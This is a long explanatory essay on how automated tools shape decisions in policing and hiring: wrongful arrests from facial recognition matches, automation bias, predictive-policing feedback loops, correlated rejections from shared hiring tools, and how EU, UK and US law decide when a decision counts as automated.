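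### Wrongful arrests in the United States

American detectives more often use facial recognition after a crime. They take a still from a security camera, and the software searches a large collection of photographs for similar faces. It can return a close lookalike even if the collection has no picture of the offender. A detective who checks only whether the two faces look alike is repeating the comparison the software already made.

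ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, from April 2026, names Kimberlee Williams and refers to at least 13 other people whom US police are publicly known to have wrongly arrested after relying on false matches. The true number is probably higher, because a suspect may never learn that police used the software. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of arrests that followed correct matches, which is unknown.

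Williams lives in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. A bank investigator there ran security footage through a facial recognition system and sent her name to the police, who obtained arrest warrants. According to *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes*, by INCLO, an international network of civil liberties groups, nobody checked whether she could have been in Maryland. She spent six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges, and she lost her job.

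Police in Fargo, North Dakota, used facial recognition to link Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Tennessee, to a series of bank frauds. Tech Newsday's *Woman jailed after facial recognition links her to crimes she didn't commit* (2026) reports that, according to police records, investigators then reviewed the surveillance footage and concluded that she matched the suspect. Lipps said she had never been to North Dakota, and records eventually proved that she had been far away at the time of the crimes.

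By then she had spent nearly six months in jail, or five according to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*. Lacsina reports in *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* that the police have acknowledged investigative errors. Christopher Gatlin, in Missouri, spent more than 16 months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges in March 2024, according to the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI.

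A January 2025 *Washington Post* investigation of eight wrongful arrests concluded that police could probably have ruled out most of the suspects through basic work such as checking alibis or comparing tattoos. These checks test the match against facts the software didn't have. A photo line-up is a weaker check, because the software has already picked someone who resembles the offender and a witness may choose that person for the same reason.

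Rules against relying on a match alone haven't always prevented this. In 2024 police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio over a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. His lawsuit, which a judge allowed to continue in November 2026, alleges that the department's policy treated matches only as leads, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). After another wrongful arrest, in Florida, the sheriff of Jacksonville said he would probably throw an officer out of his office for offering a match as probable cause, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*.

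Most of the people on the ACLU's list are Black. The ACLU blames bias in the algorithms, and tests by the US standards institute NIST found bias in most of them. But the top-ranked algorithms now show very small differences between groups, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. If the software is biased, Black suspects would face more false matches, so the officer's check would matter more for them.

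Facial recognition searches made after a crime have also gone wrong in Britain. On 8 January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury on suspicion of a burglary 100 miles from where he had been. Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software innocent man arrested* attributes the arrest to a false match. A barrister at the chambers represents Choudhury, so this is one side's account. The Metropolitan Police's record of no arrests from false alerts covers only its live cameras.

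### How a suggested match sways people

Laboratory experiments help explain why a second look may not catch a false match. In three experiments, Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed volunteers pairs of faces labelled as the same person or different people. Most labels were correct. In all three experiments, volunteers made more mistakes when the label was wrong.

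Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked volunteers to judge the similarity of pairs of faces, and told some of them what a computer or another person had decided. Labels from either source changed how much similarity the volunteers required before calling a pair a match, but didn't make them worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones. A detective affected in this way could study both photographs closely and still accept a resemblance that would otherwise have seemed too weak.

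Comparing unfamiliar faces is hard even without a misleading label. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants had to decide whether the applicant appeared in a list of similar faces chosen by the system. They got more than half of the decisions wrong for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, though specially trained facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate. Daily practice may therefore do little to improve a detective's accuracy if the detective never finds out which matches were wrong.

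None of these experiments tested police making arrests. An officer who may put an innocent person in jail has more reason to be careful than a volunteer, and can also look for other evidence. The experiments are most relevant to cases such as Lipps's, in which investigators reviewed the footage and still concluded that she matched.

### Officers who ignore the software

Police can also disregard predictions. *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (Brayne and Christin, 2021) draws on fieldwork in a large urban police department and a criminal court. Staff in both places resented the algorithms because they feared losing their skills and facing closer surveillance by managers. Some were slow to use the tools, and some obscured the data that the tools relied on. The paper concludes that discretion remained but moved to places where it was harder to see.

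Officers may have good reasons to doubt predictions. Sandhu and Fussey (2021), in *The 'uberization of policing'?*, studied British police organisations designing and testing predictive software. Many officers understood that errors and biases in crime records would affect the predictions, and a few were reluctant to use them at all. The Plainfield officers who hardly used PredPol probably lost little. A prediction can also be accurate but useless, for example if it sends officers to a car park where they already know thieves break into cars.

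When officers disregard a tool's predictions, it is also hard to find out whether the tool works. Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014) compared police districts in Shreveport, Louisiana, that received predictions of property crime with districts that used ordinary crime maps. It found no statistically significant reduction in crime, but the districts hadn't consistently carried out the planned response to the predictions, and there were only a few districts to compare. The result could mean that the predictions were no use or that the police didn't use them properly.

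### Why trusting or ignoring everything fails

The vehicle example shows what blind trust and blanket disregard have in common. Let *a* be the share of correct flags that an officer acts on, and *b* the share of false flags. The share of stops that find contraband is then:

90*a* / (90*a* + 9,999*b*)

An officer who trusts every flag has an *a* and a *b* of 1, and stops 9,999 innocent drivers to catch 90 smugglers. Suppose a more sceptical officer acts on one flag in ten, chosen at random. Both *a* and *b* are then 0.1, and this officer stops about 1,000 innocent drivers to catch about nine smugglers. Both officers find contraband in fewer than one stop in 100. The second officer is no better than the first at telling a correct flag from a false one, although an auditor might be impressed that this officer overrides the software 90% of the time.

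An officer who ignores every flag avoids stopping the innocent drivers the software flagged, but also misses the 90 smugglers. The cameras will still have recorded the movements of a million vehicles.

Review improves the odds only if *a* is higher than *b*, meaning that the officer accepts correct flags more often than false ones. The labels in the face-matching experiments made people more likely to accept both true and false matches, which would raise both *a* and *b*. Checking whether a suspect was in the state when the crime happened mostly lowers *b*, because it clears innocent people and rarely clears the offender.

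## What does oversight lose when the machine's output settles the case?

When reviewers accept nearly everything a tool recommends, its mistakes about individual people go uncorrected. The organisation also becomes less able to detect those mistakes, because some leave no trace in its records, and the records that exist may reflect the tool's earlier choices. The same error can affect a person at one employer after another. Eventually, the organisation may be unable to make the decisions without the tool. Human decision-makers cause versions of all these problems too, so it matters how much worse automation makes them.

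### Errors stop being visible

An employer never learns how well the people it rejected would have done the job. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because the "label", the outcome a model should predict, exists only for the people selected. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) describes the same problem at banks, which see whether a borrower repays only if they make the loan. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a judge who keeps a defendant in jail until the trial can't learn whether that person would have turned up in court.

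Suppose an employer uses a tool to choose 100 people from 1,000 applicants, and 80 of the 100 do the job well. If 20 of the 900 rejected applicants were also suitable, the tool found 80 of the 100 suitable people. If 400 of them were suitable, it found only 80 of 480, or one in six. The employer's records would be identical in both cases, with a success rate of 80% among the people it chose.

The developer's training data can have the same gap. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company pymetrics built models that screened job applicants by how they played a set of online games. For each role, pymetrics used the game results of at least 50 people already doing that job for the employer as examples of success, and random profiles from its own database as counterexamples. A model trained this way favours applicants who play like the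 current staff. The data don't show how well someone who plays differently would have done the job.

Even researchers with full access to an employer's files can't see how the applicants it screened out would have done. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) used past records to compare several ways of screening résumés. The researchers knew every applicant's demographics but had measures of quality only for those the firm had interviewed. If a new algorithm picked someone the firm had rejected without an interview, they couldn't observe whether the choice was good.

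In policing, most of the invisible errors are failures to flag someone. A driver who carries drugs past a number-plate camera without triggering a flag doesn't appear in any count of failures. False flags should be easier to count, but if the officer records the stop only as a traffic warning, as a "wall" stop allows, nobody can count it as a software error.

Human recruiters don't learn how the people they reject would have done either, but differences between recruiters provide some evidence. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) builds a statistical method on the fact that a person rejected by one decision-maker might have been accepted by another. Suppose an employer divides its applicants at random between a strict recruiter, who hires 10%, and a lenient one, who hires 20%. If the lenient recruiter's hires do just as well, the strict one is probably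 rejecting good people. An employer that scores everyone with one tool and one threshold can't make this comparison unless it lets through some applicants who score below the threshold.

A shared tool can also stop an organisation from trying anything new. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) simulated 1,000 people choosing in turn between two options with unknown success rates. Each person picked the option with the better record so far. If the better option had a few unlucky results early on, people could stop choosing it, and its record then never improved. This happened more often when everyone shared one record than when separate groups kept their own.

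Hedden and Raghavan defend shared algorithms against most criticism but consider this perhaps the most compelling objection. A developer could avoid the problem by giving extra credit to candidates the tool is uncertain about. They cite a study of a Fortune 500 company's data in which such an algorithm selected a more demographically diverse group than algorithms that ranked candidates only by estimated quality. But employers may not want to use one, because it means interviewing some people who look slightly worse now in order to choose better later.

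### The system can produce its own confirmation

Missing data does more harm when an organisation feeds a tool's results back into it. *To predict and serve* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) uses the example of drug crime in Oakland, California. The researchers ran PredPol's published algorithm on the city's police records to see where it would have sent officers. They used public health surveys and census data to estimate where drug users lived. According to the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's summary, *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), the algorithm would have sent officers almost exclusively to poorer, minority neighbourhoods, although drug use was much more widespread.

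The police had recorded most drug crime in those neighbourhoods because they spent more time there. Sending more patrols would produce more records, which would attract more patrols. This was a simulation, and The Markup (2021) notes that it did not involve predictions PredPol had issued to a police force. Excluding data on race, as the company says its algorithm does, would not prevent the loop, because the loop depends only on the locations of recorded crimes.

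*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with an urn of coloured balls. Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in district A and each black ball for one in district B. Every day someone draws a ball at random, and its colour determines where the only patrol goes. They then return the ball to the urn and, if the patrol finds a crime, add another of the same colour. The police record nothing about the district they didn't visit.

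Suppose that the two districts have exactly the same amount of crime, and that a patrol finds one crime wherever it goes. By chance, the records start with three crimes in A and two in B. The first few days might go like this:

| Day | Patrol goes to | Crimes recorded in A | Crimes recorded in B | Chance that the next patrol goes to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 1 | A | 4 | 2 | 67% |
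| 2 | A | 5 | 2 | 71% |
| 3 | B | 5 | 3 | 63% |
| 4 | A | 6 | 3 | 67% |

After four days, A has twice as much recorded crime as B. An analyst who compared the forecast with the records would conclude that the forecast was right, since most of the newly recorded crime was in A.

With other draws, B could have pulled ahead. The split eventually settles at a level that depends on the starting counts and early luck. A's final share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting counts. With counts of three and two, the final split has only a 15% chance of being within five percentage points of equal, and A has an 18% chance of getting more than 80% of the patrols. If the counts start at 300 and 200, luck hardly matters and A's share stays close to 60%, so the loop preserves the original imbalance without making it much worse.

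If crime rates differ even slightly, the result is more extreme. Ensign and colleagues prove that if a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other, the second district will eventually receive all the patrols. By their standard, a fair division would give that district about 52%.

The loop can take a very long time. If both districts start with ten recorded crimes and random variation evens out, the busier district would need about 20,000 recorded crimes before it had twice as many as the other. The loop works faster when the rates are further apart or when old records expire, as they do in PredPol. Ensign and colleagues ran a simulation using estimated rates of drug use for two Oakland districts, with records that gradually disappeared. Within 1,000 days, the district whose fair share of patrols was 57% was getting all of them.

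The researchers also propose discarding discovered crimes in proportion to how often police visit the district. If patrols spend 90 days in A and ten in B, and find a crime on half of those days in each, they record 45 crimes in A and five in B. The analyst then discards 90% of the crimes from A and 10% of those from B, which leaves an average of 4.5 for each and correctly shows equal crime. A police force could do this without access to the software's code, because only the inputs change. When the researchers applied a version of this correction to PredPol's algorithm, the predictions fluctuated around the correct rates but remained noisy.

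Police don't discover most crimes themselves. Victims report burglaries and car thefts regardless of where the patrols are. Ensign and colleagues accept that these reports weaken the feedback loop but show that they don't remove it. Their formula suggests that the effect can be large. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, giving public reports and police discoveries equal weight would leave the busier district with about 54% of the patrols, which is close to the fair 52% and far from 100%.

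This calculation assumes that the public reports crime at its true rate everywhere. But people who distrust the police may not call them, and people who see officers nearby may report more. The loop is therefore much more dangerous for drug possession, which police usually have to look for, than for burglary. Ensign and colleagues also found that PredPol's algorithm seemed to remain vulnerable to the loop in simulations, even with many public reports.

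Officers can create the same loop without software by returning to the streets where they made arrests before. In Oakland, according to HRDAG, the algorithm would have sent police back to communities they were already over-policing. Software can make the pattern harder to question, because a forecast looks like independent evidence that the officers were right. But analysts can correct the data that goes into an algorithm, and they have no comparable way to correct an officer's memories of a neighbourhood.

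### Errors become correlated

A biased official harms the people whose cases they handle. Adensamer and Klausner (2021), in *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop*, call this "retail bias" and contrast it with the "wholesale bias" of a system that applies to everyone. They imagine a caseworker who unconsciously favours people with asymmetrical eyebrows. At 12 cases a day and 250 working days a year, the bias affects about 3,000 people a year. If an organisation makes all 300 of its caseworkers use an algorithm with the same bias, it affects up to 900,000. Someone who suspects a caseworker of bias might manage to see a colleague instead, but switching caseworkers wouldn't help against the algorithm.

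The 300 caseworkers might each have their own biases and treat just as many people unfairly in total, but automation changes how the errors are distributed. This can also happen across organisations when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, which is called *algorithmic monoculture*. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if everyone plants the same crop.

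Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of suitable applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a particular suitable applicant is 0.2^10, or about 1 in 10 million. If all ten use the same tool and it makes the same errors for each of them, the chance is 1 in 5.

If 1,000 suitable people apply to all ten employers, there will be about 2,000 wrongful rejections whether the employers make independent errors or use the shared tool. Independent errors are spread over about 890 people, practically all of whom get accepted by another employer. With the shared tool, the same 200 people are rejected by all ten employers.

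The philosopher Kathleen Creel and several co-authors have made the best-known moral case against this kind of exclusion. In a later version of her argument, as Hedden and Raghavan summarise it, people whom every employer screens out could reasonably object to the system if a cheap alternative would spread rejections more widely. Creel favours adding some randomness to each employer's screening.

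### How correlated are real hiring tools?

The best measurement comes from pymetrics data that Bommasani and colleagues obtained, covering about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The company's models scored each application from 0 to 1 and recommended those above 0.5. On average, they did not recommend 42% of applications.

Of the people who applied for four positions, the models recommended 10% for none of the four. If each position had independently turned down 42% of applicants, about 3% would have been turned down for all four. The researchers' more careful comparison uses each position's actual rejection rate, and it also shows more people turned down everywhere than expected by chance. Their headline figure is that 4% of people who applied for ten positions were recommended for none, but only 522 people made exactly ten applications,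 so that is about 20 people. The result for four applications is based on more than 35,000 people.

Pymetrics, which assesses job applicants through games, reused each applicant's results for 330 days. For most of a year, someone who played badly because of a headache could be judged on those results in every application that used pymetrics. Some employers also used the same model, so a rejection by one guaranteed a rejection by the others.

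The researchers ran 939 applicants from a random sample through 495 models, and each was recommended by at least 52. But an applicant can't apply for everything. For positions similar to those people had applied for, applicants would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below one in 1,000. If the decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough.

These figures measure correlated rejections, which are not necessarily correlated errors. Ten good recruiters working separately would also tend to reject the same unsuitable person. The researchers had no independent measure of how suitable anyone was, so they can't tell how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes. They compare their results with an earlier experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies and found that rejections were close to independent.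 But Kline and colleagues had designed the applications to be equally appealing, which removed one of the main reasons employers would agree. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the extra agreement came from sharing a supplier.

The data also show how an average can hide bias. US regulators look for "adverse impact", which usually means that a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate and that the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions combined, no racial group fell below the four-fifths threshold. When Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately, about 11% had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and these positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. Only about 40% of applicants had stated their race.

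Buying from different suppliers may not solve the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 language models from five companies rate résumés against job descriptions, and compared the ratings with human ones. The models tended to make the same errors, especially the more accurate ones. They then simulated 20 employers, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the employers had chosen at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would have got no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of those applicants may have been a poor fit.

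### Is a shared tool worse overall?

A shared tool can make hiring worse for employers as well as unfair to individuals. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that this can happen even if the tool is more accurate than each employer's own judgment. In their model, two firms each hire one person, in random order, and the second firm takes the best candidate left on its list. If both use the tool's ranking, the second firm gets the tool's second choice, whereas making its own ranking would add an independent judgment of the candidates. Under certain conditions, that second opinion is worth more than the tool's extra accuracy. Each firm still does better by using the tool, whatever the other does, so both adopt it and together hire worse people than if neither had. The result applies when the tool is only somewhat better than the humans, and sharing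 a nearly perfect tool does no harm.

Raghavan has since written, with Hedden, the fullest reply to the critics of monoculture. They point out that a shared tool doesn't change the number of jobs. If ten firms use the same ranking and the first hires the top candidate, the runner-up is now first on everyone else's list. Rejection by one firm therefore doesn't mean rejection by all, and as many people end up unemployed as when every firm has its own tool. The ten-employer example has a different result only because of its assumption that employers reject a fixed share of people, whether or not they fill their vacancies.

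Human decisions are also far from independent. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. A single algorithm might be easier to check for such biases than many separate ones. It could also combine the assessments of many tools. In their simulations, a shared tool that averaged everyone's estimates chose better candidates than separate tools did, but they are unsure whether anyone could build such a tool in practice.

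Other work also suggests the economic damage is limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that in its model of a hiring market, monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when every firm used the same model, because they had several offers to choose from.

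These replies convincingly answer the claim that shared tools cause unemployment, but they are less reassuring about oversight. If ten employers judge an applicant separately and nine say yes, the tenth has some reason to question its rejection. If all ten reject the applicant using the same tool, their decisions reflect only one opinion, yet a recruiter who notices that nobody else has hired the applicant may take this as confirmation that the score was right.

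### The power to take the decision back decays

The longer an employer uses a screening tool, the harder it becomes to return to human judgment if the tool turns out to have a serious fault. Suppose an employer has five recruiters who can each assess 1,000 applications a month. It buys a screening tool and keeps two of the recruiters. Over the next few years, applications rise from 5,000 a month to 20,000, partly because applicants use AI to apply for more jobs. Assessing them all without the tool would take 20 recruiters. The employer now has two, and had only five before it bought the tool.

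Employers in the pymetrics data received an average of 2,404 applications per position. At five minutes per application, one recruiter would need about 200 hours, or five full working weeks, to read them all. Bommasani and colleagues treat "not recommended" as equivalent to rejection because they consider it infeasible for people to review every application.

The remaining staff may also lose the ability to assess applicants, a fear some recruiters expressed in interviews with Surati and colleagues. New recruiters may never develop it. If the organisation promotes them to supervise the tool, they will be checking work they have never done.

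The organisation can also lose track of why it chose people. If a recruiter writes "no experience with night shifts", a colleague can question that reason or apply it to the next candidate, but can do neither with a score of 0.43 from a set of games. An employer that stopped using pymetrics would have known whom the models had recommended, but its recruiters couldn't have applied the same standard themselves. Even the supplier can struggle to re-create old decisions. When Bommasani and colleagues asked pymetrics to run 1,000 past applicants through its models, they got results for only 939, because the company had changed its infrastructure over the years.

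Relying on a few suppliers makes the problem larger. In 2023, more than 60% of the 100 largest US companies used the hiring software HireVue. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a long HireVue outage could delay or disrupt hiring at thousands of employers, including federal agencies.

Police forces have found some systems easy to give up. Los Angeles dropped PredPol and Chicago abandoned its list of people at risk of violence, and officers in both cities could still decide for themselves where to patrol and whom to investigate. Live facial recognition is harder to give up, because no team of officers could compare hundreds of thousands of passers-by with a watchlist. A force that switches off the cameras has to find wanted people in other ways, which will be harder if it has moved detectives and money away from those methods.

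Organisations can lose control of human decisions too. An employer that leaves its recruitment to an agency for ten years will have few people who know how to do it, and an experienced recruiter may retire without writing down the reasons for past decisions. But recruiters seldom all leave at once, and colleagues can ask those still there what they were looking for. The evidence that automation makes this loss worse consists mainly of workload figures and recruiters' own accounts. Employers could test this better by switching off their screening tools for one vacancy and recording how long the work takes and how well their staff do it.

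## When does the law treat a decision as automated?

Some laws apply only if no person was meaningfully involved in a decision. Others apply whenever software influences the decision, even if a person makes it. An applicant's right to an explanation or a human review often depends on which test the law uses.

If software picks ten names from 500 CVs and a manager glances at the list and invites all ten to interview, Ropes & Gray thinks the decision would probably count as automated under both EU and UK data protection law. If the manager read all 500 CVs carefully before choosing, those laws' rules on automated decisions would not apply. The EU's AI Act would still class the tool as high-risk, because that classification depends on what the tool is for.

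### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the example of online recruitment without any human intervention.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, treats this rule as a ban with exceptions, although the wording suggests a right that people have to invoke. An organisation may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

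Employers can rarely rely on consent, because an applicant who wants the job isn't in a good position to refuse. They have a better chance with the contract exception. In guidelines finalised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities give the example of a popular employer that may need software to sift tens of thousands of applications because its staff couldn't practically do so. An employer with 200 applicants would struggle to make the same argument.

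Under the same guidelines, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal closely examined what reviewers had done in the case of four Uber drivers, whose accounts the company had deactivated after its software flagged suspected fraud. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that the court found Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention for three of the four. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber hadn't shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. The drivers didn't have to prove that the reviewers had failed to think, which would have been almost impossible for outsiders.

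### When the score is the decision

In December 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated how likely someone was to repay a loan, and a bank had then refused to lend. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The ruling limits the argument that a company selling scores only supplies information and that its customer makes the decision.

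The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its score, and the bank couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

A job applicant could use the reasoning in the SCHUFA ruling against an employer whose managers reject nearly everyone with a low score, arguing that the score is the decision and the manager only carries it out. The comparison isn't exact, because SCHUFA decided for itself how to score people, whereas a recruitment supplier often processes applications on an employer's instructions, which would normally leave the employer responsible. The ruling also leaves open how heavily someone must rely on a score before the score counts as the decision.

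In February 2025 the Court ruled on a case in which an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but a company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. A rejected job applicant might learn, for instance, that another year's experience would have raised their score above the threshold.

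If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests. The right to this explanation is clearest when the decision falls under Article 22. An employer that can prove a person properly reviewed the application may therefore not have to explain the score.

### Is Article 22 changing?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital law. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban on automated decisions and make them easier.

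The proposal would also change the contract exception. At present, the fact that a person could make the decision just as effectively can count against an organisation's claim that automation is necessary. Under the proposal, that fact would no longer be enough to defeat the claim. Turki describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applies this change to the Uber case and concludes that Uber would have been in a stronger position.

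The Council, which represents the EU's member states, has been less keen. In March 2026 *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed a draft that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. By May the Council had returned to a broader rewrite, according to Barczentewicz's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), but it restored the "right not to be subject" wording, and with it the ban in principle. It also moved the point about contracts into a recital, an explanatory passage that can influence how courts read a law but doesn't bind them. Barczentewicz, who supports the reform, considers that point the most useful of the Commission's clarifications and regrets its removal from the main text.

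The Council of the EU announced its agreed negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November, so the existing Article 22 remains in force.

### EU rules for the police

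The GDPR doesn't cover police work against crime. A separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive, requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. Article 11 allows exceptions if EU or national law authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. Consent and contracts don't count as exceptions. The article also prohibits profiling that leads to discrimination based on sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health.

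This ban seldom affects the tools described earlier, because an officer usually decides whether to stop or arrest someone. It matters more for a risk score that determines whom the police watch. The SCHUFA reasoning might extend to such a score, but that case concerned the GDPR.

EU law is stricter about airline passenger records, which national units screen for possible terrorists and serious criminals. A person must individually review every match. In *Ligue des droits humains*, a 2022 case brought by a Belgian human rights group, the Court of Justice ruled out using self-learning software that can change its own criteria for this screening. One reason was that reviewers might be unable to find out why the software had flagged a passenger, which would make their review pointless.

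### The AI Act

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if its developer intends it for certain purposes, so the classification mostly doesn't depend on whether a person or the system makes the decision. In hiring, these purposes include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. In policing, they include remote facial recognition, some assessments of a person's risk of offending, and profiling people during an investigation.

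A system can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it doesn't materially influence decisions, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task such as scheduling interviews. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, so software that scores applicants on personality or likely performance must follow the rules however carefully a recruiter checks the scores.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Employers and police forces must assign this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote facial recognition, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but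 EU or national law can exempt the police from this check as disproportionate. Meeting these requirements does not guarantee that the oversight works.

The Act also bans some uses outright. Since February 2025, nobody in the EU may use AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. For example, a police force couldn't rank residents by their likelihood of offending using only their age, address and spending. The ban doesn't cover software that helps people assess someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts, such as a suspect's fingerprints at the scene. The word "solely" is open to dispute here too, because adding other evidence may turn a banned system into a permitted high-risk one. The ban generally doesn't cover forecasts about places rather than people.

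Most of the high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a separate part of the omnibus, which moved faster than the GDPR amendments. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates its entry into force to 27 July, six days before the original deadline. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the rules will apply to the hiring and police uses listed above from 2 December 2027. They will apply to high-risk AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

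If a system is already on the market or in use on the new date, the rules will apply only once someone significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A private employer could therefore keep using an unchanged hiring tool from 2027 indefinitely without complying, while a police force would have less than three years to make an equivalent system comply.

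The postponement doesn't affect the ban on predicting crime from profiling. But the same regulation weakens a duty that already applied to every organisation using AI. Employers and police forces previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they must take measures to support the development of that literacy.

### The UK's test

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement in taking it. When judging whether involvement was meaningful, organisations must consider, among other things, how far they reached the decision through profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

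The Act permits more automation than the GDPR. Ropes & Gray explains that an organisation can rely on nearly any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, so an employer may automate rejections on the basis of its own legitimate interests. The employer must tell applicants about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. But if the decision uses sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, the employer needs explicit consent or must show both a substantial public interest and that the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

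The ICO's use cases, described earlier, are based on this test. They count a rejection as an automated decision if the applicant scored below a minimum pass mark, or was rejected from a ranked list without anyone reading the application, but not if the rejection was based on yes-or-no eligibility questions. That exception makes sense for a work permit, but it is less convincing for required qualifications, which the ICO also includes. An applicant with an equivalent foreign qualification might answer "no", and nobody would consider whether it was good enough.

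A scoring tool stays outside the rules only if a person decides whether each candidate moves to the next stage. That person must have the training and authority to disagree with the tool, and must not give its recommendations disproportionate weight. If several candidates have similar qualifications, a person must choose whom to interview, but can take the software's recommendation into account. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, the participants who copied a biased AI were choosing between equally qualified candidates, and they made the final choice. Evidence that managers made the final choice therefore wouldn't be enough for an employer to show that they weren't giving the AI too much weight.

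UK police forces follow separate rules when they use personal data to fight crime. The 2025 Act gave these rules the same test of meaningful human involvement, but the rules cover only decisions with an adverse legal effect or a similarly significant adverse effect. If a solely automated decision uses sensitive data, including the biometric data used in facial recognition, the police need the person's explicit consent or a law that requires or authorises the decision.

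The police must normally offer the same safeguards as an employer, but can withhold them when necessary, for example to avoid obstructing an investigation or to protect public or national security. If they do, a person must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful involvement. This is a real check, but the individual may not know it is happening and so can't point out a mistake. The rules wouldn't normally apply to a stop after a facial recognition alert, because an officer decides whether to approach.

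### State and city laws in the United States

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers hiring tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules define this narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If an employer gave a tool's score 30% of the weight, and a work sample and an interview 35% each, the law wouldn't apply, although the score could easily decide who gets the job. Employers that use a covered tool must obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates.

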